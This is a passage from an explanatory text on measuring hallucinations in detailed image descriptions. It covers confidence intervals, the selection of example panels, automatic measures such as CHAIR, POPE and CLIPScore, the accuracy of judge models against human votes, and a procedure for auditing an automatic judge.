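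Each score also needs an interval. Cheng and colleagues recalculated CapArena's scores on 1,000 resamples. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared resampling with a formula that tolerates some misfit in the model, and chose the formula because its intervals were narrower in large samples. To compare two models, it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. A common rule, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, treats models with overlapping intervals as indistinguishable, which is too strict. If two independent scores are 0.3 apart and each has a standard error of 0.1, their 95% intervals overlap, but the difference is significant (z = 2.1).

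Rankings can be fragile even with a huge number of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes, so a random loss of the same size would rarely have this effect. The finding mostly shows how close the top models were. In the example with 70 decided pairs, removing seven of A's wins would be enough to make the result nonsignificant, but putting B ahead would require removing 23.

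Comparing many models also produces more false alarms. CapArena's 105 pairings would yield about five "significant" differences at the 5% level even if all the writers were equally good. Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores of nine language models on a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were significant when tested alone but not after a correction for all 36 pairings. Chandrahas had only overall scores, and question-by-question data might have separated more of the models.

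Even with only two models, a team that asks about unsupported details, irrelevant details and overall preference runs three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 3 = 0.017. The 46 to 24 result is still significant at this stricter threshold.

### What a printed example can show

Papers often illustrate a comparison with panels that show an image, two texts about it, and the errors in red. Cheng and colleagues also mark the better wording in green and add the reason for the vote. One of their panels shows a large dog on somebody's lap in a chair by the water. GPT-4o described a person with the head of a dog and lost the vote to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which described a dog sitting on a person.

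That panel proves that a leading model of 2024 could make this mistake, and it explains the vote. Panels can also show how annotators applied a rule. In another pair, a model described a dealership as having a large inventory based on the cars parked outside its showroom. The annotator called this "baseless speculation" and preferred the other text. This example shows how the annotators treated unsupported inferences more clearly than the word "precision" in the guidelines does.

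Panels of examples can't show how often an error occurs. Cheng and colleagues list four common mistakes, including misread clocks, and print one example of each. The clock example shows that the mistake happens, but to call it common, they would need to report how many clocks the models described and how many they got wrong. A model with errors in 2% of 1,000 texts still produces about 20 bad ones, enough to fill several pages with marked errors.

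Even a random selection can miss a rare error. If 2% of texts contain it, the chance that it appears at least once in 50 random examples is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

A team would need 149 random examples for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 2% of texts. A sample without the error doesn't prove that it never occurs. If the true rate were 5.8%, 50 random texts would still be free of it 5% of the time, so finding none in 50 leaves a rate of about 6% possible. That may be good enough when the error is an invented cup, but not when it is a wrong medicine dose.

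Deliberately difficult examples can expose weaknesses that average scores hide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, use them to test image-generating models, with tasks such as reassembling a jigsaw puzzle. The same approach would work for descriptions, as long as readers know that the examples were chosen for their difficulty.

### How rarely papers count errors

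van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) set out to write an overview of the errors that text-generating systems make. They had to give up because too few papers reported any. The result was *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, where NLG stands for natural language generation. They looked for error analyses, in which people systematically find errors, sort them into types and count them.

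| Conference | Papers that could have included an error analysis | Papers that did |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 0 (0%) |
| 2015 | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| 2020 | 35 | 4 (11%) |

More than half of these 71 papers mentioned no errors in their systems' output. The three conferences were small and specialized, and most of the papers were not about images, but the same habit of not reporting errors would explain why so many image papers show a few panels but give no counts.

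A follow-up by largely the same group, *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research* (2023), cites a figure from *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) of about 23% for papers at three conferences in 2021. The rise from 11% may not be a real improvement, because the conferences were different. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from 2023 and found human evaluation in 59 of them, but didn't count error analyses.

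The follow-up also asked researchers what stopped them from doing error analyses. Of the 32 who answered the question about time, 26 said they would be more likely to do one if they had more time. Money and attention from reviewers came next, with 24 each. The survey's 72 participants were volunteers, so they may care about error analysis more than most researchers do. The people who ran the survey also openly favor it.

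Software could save some of that time. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a language model examines faulty texts and writes a report on the types of problem, with counts. But it names only the most important problem in each text, so a description with an invented cat and a wrong number of pigeons would count as one problem. A team that wants to count every unsupported detail still needs span annotation.

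### Choosing the examples

The 2023 paper calls flattering examples "cherries" and unflattering ones "lemons". Researchers who pick either by hand can create almost any impression. The procedure below uses the 100 pairs from the start of this section and leaves most of the choice to chance.

1. Before anyone sees the votes, write down how many pairs the report will print and how a program will draw them. Include a rule for pairs that the team can't publish, for instance because a photograph shows somebody's child. The next pair in the random order should replace them.
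2. Draw six pairs at random from all 100, including the ties. Leave out any images that the team studied while developing its model. As van Miltenburg and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper, developers have probably already fixed the errors they saw there.
3. Draw two more from the 24 pairs that the favored model lost. The six random pairs would include none of these about 18% of the time, and readers would then see no case in which A's text was worse.
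4. If some pairs had several judges, draw two on which the judges disagreed. These show readers where the instructions were unclear or where tastes differed.
5. Print both texts in full, with every vote and the judges' reasons. Mark the errors in the winning text as well as in the losing one.

Most of CapArena's example pairs are excerpts, so a reader can't tell whether the preferred text contains an error in the part left out. The two descriptions of the pink toy car appear in full, so a reader can notice that they give different colors for the roof. Ten full pairs of descriptions as long as those in DOCCI come to about 2,700 words, so a short paper may have to move some of them to an appendix.

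The label on each panel should give the group the pair came from and the size of that group, for example "one of 24 pairs that A lost". It should also describe the error, such as "there is no fork in the picture", but leave out guesses about the cause, which readers can't check from the text alone.

Next to the panels, the team should print a table showing how many of each model's texts contain each type of error, and how well the annotators agreed on that type. If the table lists an invented animal in 2 of A's 100 texts and 9 of B's, a reader who has just seen a panel with an invented cat can judge how representative that example is.

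## Using automatic measures alongside human judges

Checking texts by hand is slow and expensive. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid 12 yuan for each long description checked, or 17 yuan if it contained errors. A developer who tests a new version of a model every few days can't repeat this each time, so most teams also use automatic measures. Some count objects, some measure how closely a text matches a human description or the image, and some use another model, the judge model, to assess the text.

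### Counting objects that are not there

CHAIR, a measure Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs photographs that come with a list of the objects in them. A program picks out the object words in a caption, converts them to standard names, so that "player" becomes "person", and checks each name against the list. The list combines the labels of people who outlined objects in the photograph with the objects named in human captions. Using only one of these sources made the error rates too high, because each leaves out objects that the other includes.

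The measure has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = (absent objects mentioned) / (all objects mentioned)

CHAIRₛ = (captions that mention an absent object) / (all captions).

If a caption mentions eight objects and two of them are absent from the image, CHAIRᵢ is 2 / 8 = 0.25. If 30 of 100 captions mention at least one absent object, CHAIRₛ is 30 / 100 = 0.30. The two figures can differ widely for the same texts. If each of those 100 captions mentions eight objects, and the 30 faulty ones each include two absent objects, CHAIRᵢ for the whole set is only 60 / 800 = 0.075. Researchers therefore have to state which version they use.

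The list covers only 80 kinds of object. In the description of the shelter's dog, CHAIR would count an invented cup but not an invented collar, because collars aren't on the list. CHAIR also doesn't count omissions or wrong colors, numbers or actions.

To compare CHAIR with human opinion, Rohrbach and colleagues had three people rate captions by five models for each of 500 images. METEOR, an older score based on shared words, had a correlation of 0.269 with the ratings, and adding CHAIRᵢ raised it to 0.304. CHAIR therefore provides some information that METEOR lacks, but the two together leave most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

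### Asking yes/no questions

POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues published in 2023, avoids having to find object words in free text by asking a model questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" and counting the right answers. Some questions are about objects that are not in the image. Some of these objects are chosen at random, some are common in the whole photo collection, and some often appear with objects that are in the image. The last group tests whether a model wrongly reports objects that usually appear together, such as a fork beside a plate.

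A model can pass this test and still write bad descriptions. Sun and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 sometimes answered that an object was absent right after describing it. Cheng and colleagues found that POPE scores differed little between models whose detailed descriptions varied in quality.

POPE takes its labels from COCO, and some of them are wrong. For *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein relabeled the images and found that the errors were spread unevenly across the parts of the test. Using the corrected labels noticeably changed the models' ranking. If the original annotators overlooked a chair, a model that correctly answers "yes" when asked about it is marked as hallucinating. Small differences between high-scoring models may therefore be due more to label errors than to how often the models hallucinate.

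### Measuring similarity

METEOR and CIDEr, which compare a text with human captions, penalize wrong words, but a text can still score well if enough of its other words match. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a woman on a cell phone. One model's caption added that she was sitting on a bench, which wasn't in the picture, yet it got a CIDEr score of 0.87. A caption that mentioned only the woman and the phone got 0.54.

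Tuning a model for such a score can therefore make it hallucinate more. In the earlier experiment by Dai and colleagues, tuning raised one system's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2 (on a scale 100 times larger), but also raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Other measures compare the text with the image itself. CLIP turns the image into a vector v and the text into a vector t, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

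similarity = (v · t) / (|v| |t|).

CLIPScore measures how similar CLIP's vector for the image is to its vector for the text. It needs no human caption, so it is convenient for new photographs, but it represents the whole text with a single vector. In a long description, replacing "a bare neck" with "a collar" barely changes that vector. The original CLIP also accepts only 77 tokens, so it never processes the end of a long description, where many of the errors are.

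Similarity models such as CLIP have problems besides the length limit. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a version of CLIP for longer texts did only slightly better than the original. In *HalDec-Bench*, two similarity models performed close to chance even when assessing one sentence at a time. One of them, TripletCLIP, was trained specifically to capture how the parts of a scene fit together.

### How the measures compare with human votes

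Cheng and colleagues used the votes from CapArena to test these measures on detailed descriptions. They checked how often a measure's result matched a person's verdict on the same pair, with ties included. They also compared the ranking of models based on the measure's results with the ranking from human votes, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

| Measure | Basis for the verdict | Same verdict as a person | Rank correlation |
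|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a reference | Image, both texts and a human description | 62.7% | 0.943 |
| GPT-4o | Image and both texts | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| Length | The longer text wins | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | Words shared with a human description | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| VDC-Score | Questions drawn from a human description | 55.7% | 0.890 |
| CIDEr | Phrases shared with a human description | 38.4% | −0.279 |
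| CLIPScore | Similarity to the image | 32.5% | −0.574 |

Human judges agreed with each other on 68.3% of pairs, so GPT-4o came fairly close to the human level. Random guessing would have matched people on about 33% to 42% of pairs, if between a tenth and a third of the verdicts were ties. CIDEr is within that range and CLIPScore is slightly below it. On the pairs that people found easiest, CLIPScore matched them only 26.6% of the time. It must have regularly scored the worse description higher, which also explains why it ranked the models almost in reverse.

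A rule that always chooses the longer text agreed with people more often than METEOR did. For the most closely matched models, the rule agreed with people on 52.1% of pairs, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 55.7%. Anyone who reports how often a judge model agrees with people should therefore also report how often the length rule does.

Cheng and colleagues turned their best method into an automatic test, CapArena-Auto. The model being tested describes 600 photographs, and GPT-4o compares its descriptions with those of three other models, using a human description as a reference. The model gets one point for a win, loses one for a defeat and gets nothing for a tie. A test costs about $4. The paper reports a 94.3% correlation with human rankings, which is a rank correlation of 0.943 and not the percentage of verdicts that are right.

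The ranked models also differ widely in quality, from LLaVA-1.5 to GPT-4o, which makes them easier to put in order than two current models of similar strength. GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the three opponents, so any preference for its own style would affect the scores.

### Why a good ranking can include many wrong verdicts

Suppose people compare models A and B on 1,000 images and prefer A's text on 600 of them. A judge model gives the wrong verdict on a quarter of the pairs, regardless of which model wrote the better text. It gives A 450 of its 600 wins and wrongly adds 100 of B's 400, for a total of 550. In general, if s is A's true share and c is the share of correct verdicts,

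A's share according to the judge = s × c + (1 − s) × (1 − c).

Here the result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. The 250 wrong verdicts reduce A's lead but leave the ranking correct, and with 1,000 pairs a lead of 55% to 45% is unlikely to be luck.

A second judge is wrong on only 150 pairs, but every mistake favors B, perhaps because B writes longer texts. It gives A 450 wins and ranks B first. It is more accurate than the first judge on individual pairs but worse at ranking the models.

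Cheng and colleagues measured this kind of bias by comparing each model's win rate under an automatic measure with its win rate among human judges. The average difference was 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR. They conclude that the differences between GPT-4o's judgments and people's were mostly random, which would explain its good ranking.

*Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions* (2025) reports a similar result. Its dataset, DOCCI-Critique, contains 1,400 descriptions that 14 VLMs wrote of 100 images, with more than 10,000 human judgments on whether individual sentences are correct. The researchers trained a model to judge sentences and explain their errors. Its ranking of the 14 VLMs correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. This is excellent evidence for choosing between those VLMs, but a team deciding whether to publish a particular description needs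 to know how often the trained model is right about a single text.

### Finding the wrong sentence

*HalDec-Bench* tests this. It contains about 104,000 sentences that people labeled correct or incorrect, with the same "unknown" category as AlignBench. A judge model receives the image and one sentence and gives a score from 0 to 100. The judge's result is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct sentence higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%.

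| Judge model | Sentences by ShareGPT4V | Sentences by GPT-4o | Sentences by GPT-5 | Sentences by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripletCLIP | 50.7% | 53.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% |

Errors were harder to find in text written by better models, so a judge that works well on an old model's descriptions may fail on a new model's.

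Judge models also do badly on their own texts. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge on average, but on its own sentences it did worse than GPT-4o. Gemini's errors are hard for every judge, which explains part of the drop. But GPT-4o also gave its own incorrect sentences higher scores than incorrect sentences by Llama 4. A model that misreads a picture while describing it will probably misread it again while checking the description, so the judge should come from a different developer.

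Judges also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a description, whether or not they were correct. They saw each sentence separately and didn't know its position, so they may have been reacting to the general wording of opening sentences. They were also poor at detecting wrong numbers and directions, such as which way an animal is facing.

Even an imperfect judge can be useful as a filter. In AlignBench, 8.2% of all GPT-4o's sentences were wrong, compared with 5.0% of the 20% that Llama 4 scored highest. But filtering this way discarded the other 80%, most of which were correct. That is acceptable for collecting training data, but not for checking a description that somebody is waiting to read.

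Naming the type of error is difficult too. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3 assign one of SHEEP's five error labels, or "none", to whole answers. They counted its label as correct if at least one of the three annotators had used it. Even by this lenient rule, Gemma 3's label was correct for only 46% to 57% of the answers by VLMs, depending on which model wrote them, and for 66% of those that people had written with deliberate errors. It missed many errors in the random sample and raised many false alarms among the answers it had selected as likely to be wrong.

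### Finding the wrong words

The SHROOM-Visions competition used SHEEP to test programs that mark the exact hallucinated words. Twenty-seven teams made more than 600 submissions in 2026. Each program had to estimate the probability that each character in an answer belonged to a hallucination. Vázquez and colleagues compared these probabilities with the share of annotators who marked each character, and measured the overlap between the program's marks and the combined marks of all three annotators.

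The best averages across the four languages were 0.58 for correlation and 0.51 for overlap. When the type of error also had to match, the best correlation was 0.46. Perfect scores aren't a realistic target, because the average overlap between two annotators was only 0.35 on English model outputs. The programs' higher overlap doesn't show that they are better than people, because their marks were compared with everything that any of three people had marked, not with one person's marks, and the test included the easier human-written answers.

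Programs also earned part of their score by leaving answers unmarked. The annotators had marked nothing in 15.5% to 25.5% of the test answers, depending on the language. A program that also marked nothing in such an answer got full credit for it, so one that never marked anything would have scored between 0.155 and 0.255 for overlap. The submitted programs left more answers unmarked than the annotators did (30.7% to 46.0%), so an answer without automatic marks may still contain an error.

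The competition is also weak evidence about which program is best. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test answers, the leading English program finished anywhere from first to tenth in 95% of the resulting rankings.

Ehsan and colleagues, whose program came first in three of the four languages on the correlation measures, combined five judge models from four model families. They kept a mark if at least two models agreed on it. Requiring three votes lowered every score on the final test, probably because most of the human marks had each been made by only one annotator.

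The number of judges that marked a character was a fair guide to how many people had.

| Judge models that marked the character | Average number of annotators, out of three | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 633,649 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 86,999 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 19,838 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 9,171 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 5,968 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 5,260 |

At least one judge marked about 17% of the text, and this part contained about 55% of the annotators' marks (the product of the last two columns). Starting with it would save a lot of time, but someone who read nothing else would miss the other 45%. Some of those marks may be debatable, but others will be real errors.

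Long descriptions are harder still. DetailVerifyBench contains 1,000 images, including charts, film frames and screenshots, with descriptions by Gemini 3 Pro that average over 200 words. People corrected each description with as few changes as possible, and the changed words became the marks. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of the program's marked words that were wrong) with recall R (the share of the wrong words that it marked):

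F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The open model Qwen3.5-397B scored highest on these real errors, at 0.13, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12. The descriptions had only about one marked error for every 117 words, so even a few false alarms per description would outnumber the real errors. Gemini 3 Pro found 40% of the wrong words in misread text but only 9% of those in wrong spatial relations. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

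Wang and colleagues also planted errors in the corrected descriptions. One model changed details, and a second model tried to spot the changes without seeing the image. The team removed the changes the second model caught, leaving those that should be detectable only with the image. Judge models still found the planted errors much easier to detect than real ones, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 0.66 on planted errors and 0.12 on real ones. But the models finished in nearly the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Planted errors are therefore an easy way to choose between judge models, but scores on them greatly overstate how many real errors the chosen model will find.

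### Giving the judge a reference text

Some studies report much better agreement with people. In *Devils in Question Relay*, from September 2026, GPT-4.1 scored captions for video with sound. Its preferences matched people's on 89% of pairs about sound and 87% of pairs about video, while people agreed with each other on 93% and 90%. However, GPT-4.1 compared the captions with the same reference texts that the people used, without receiving the video or sound. The task was also narrower than checking ordinary captions, since the videos had soundtracks from other clips.

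The study is good evidence that a judge model can compare texts almost as consistently as people can, but it doesn't show that the model can check a caption against a picture. In CapArena, where the judge had to use the image, adding a human description left agreement on single pairs unchanged and improved the ranking only slightly.

PoSh, the measure that Ananthram and colleagues introduced, breaks both the model's description and the human reference into objects, their properties and the relations between them. A language model then checks which parts of each text appear in the other. Parts found only in the model's text count as possible mistakes, and parts found only in the human text count as omissions. A person can therefore trace a low score to particular words, which makes the score easier to check.

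All these methods depend on the quality of the reference. If the human writer left out the poster in the window, a judge that relies on the reference may treat a correct mention of it as a hallucination. Someone also has to write the references first, so they are most practical for a fixed set of test images that a team will reuse many times.

### Dividing the work

Judge models work well for repeated tests during development, when developers need to know whether a new version is clearly better or worse than the last. They can also sort a large batch of texts so that people check the most suspicious ones first. Two or three judges from different developers are better than one, because a person can then review the texts on which they disagree. A judge that compares pairs should see each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order should count as undecided. CHAIR and POPE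 are mainly useful for comparison with older results, and CLIPScore should not be used to choose between long descriptions.

People should make the final comparison between models of similar quality, where judge models agree with them least. They should also check numbers, directions, positions and any detail that could cause harm, such as a medicine dose, even if no judge model has marked it. None of the tests described here measured whether a judge model can recognize which details are irrelevant to a particular reader, so for now people should judge relevance too. GROOViST can show that the nouns in a story match the photographs, but a person still has to decide whether an invented motive is acceptable.

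A judge model also needs an audit on the team's own texts. Suppose it marks 300 of 1,000 descriptions as faulty. The team draws 100 at random from those 300 and another 100 from the 700 it passed, mixes them, and has people check them without knowing the judge's verdicts. They find errors in 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. The estimated number of faulty descriptions is

300 × 0.80 + 700 × 0.10 = 310.

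The judge's figure of 300 is almost right only because its 60 false alarms nearly cancel out the 70 faulty texts it missed. It found 240 of the 310 faulty texts, or 77%. With samples of this size, the true error rate is probably between 26% and 36%.

The sample of texts the judge passed is the part teams are most likely to skip, since checking 100 descriptions to find 10 errors seems wasteful. Without it, the team would know how many of the judge's flagged errors were false, but not how many errors the judge had missed.

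To compare two models, the team should audit the automatic judge separately on each model's texts. A judge that misses 5% of one model's faulty texts and 30% of the other's will favor the second model, even if it is accurate on average. The team should repeat the audit whenever it changes the judge, the models or the kind of image, because a judge that catches an old model's mistakes may miss a new one's.
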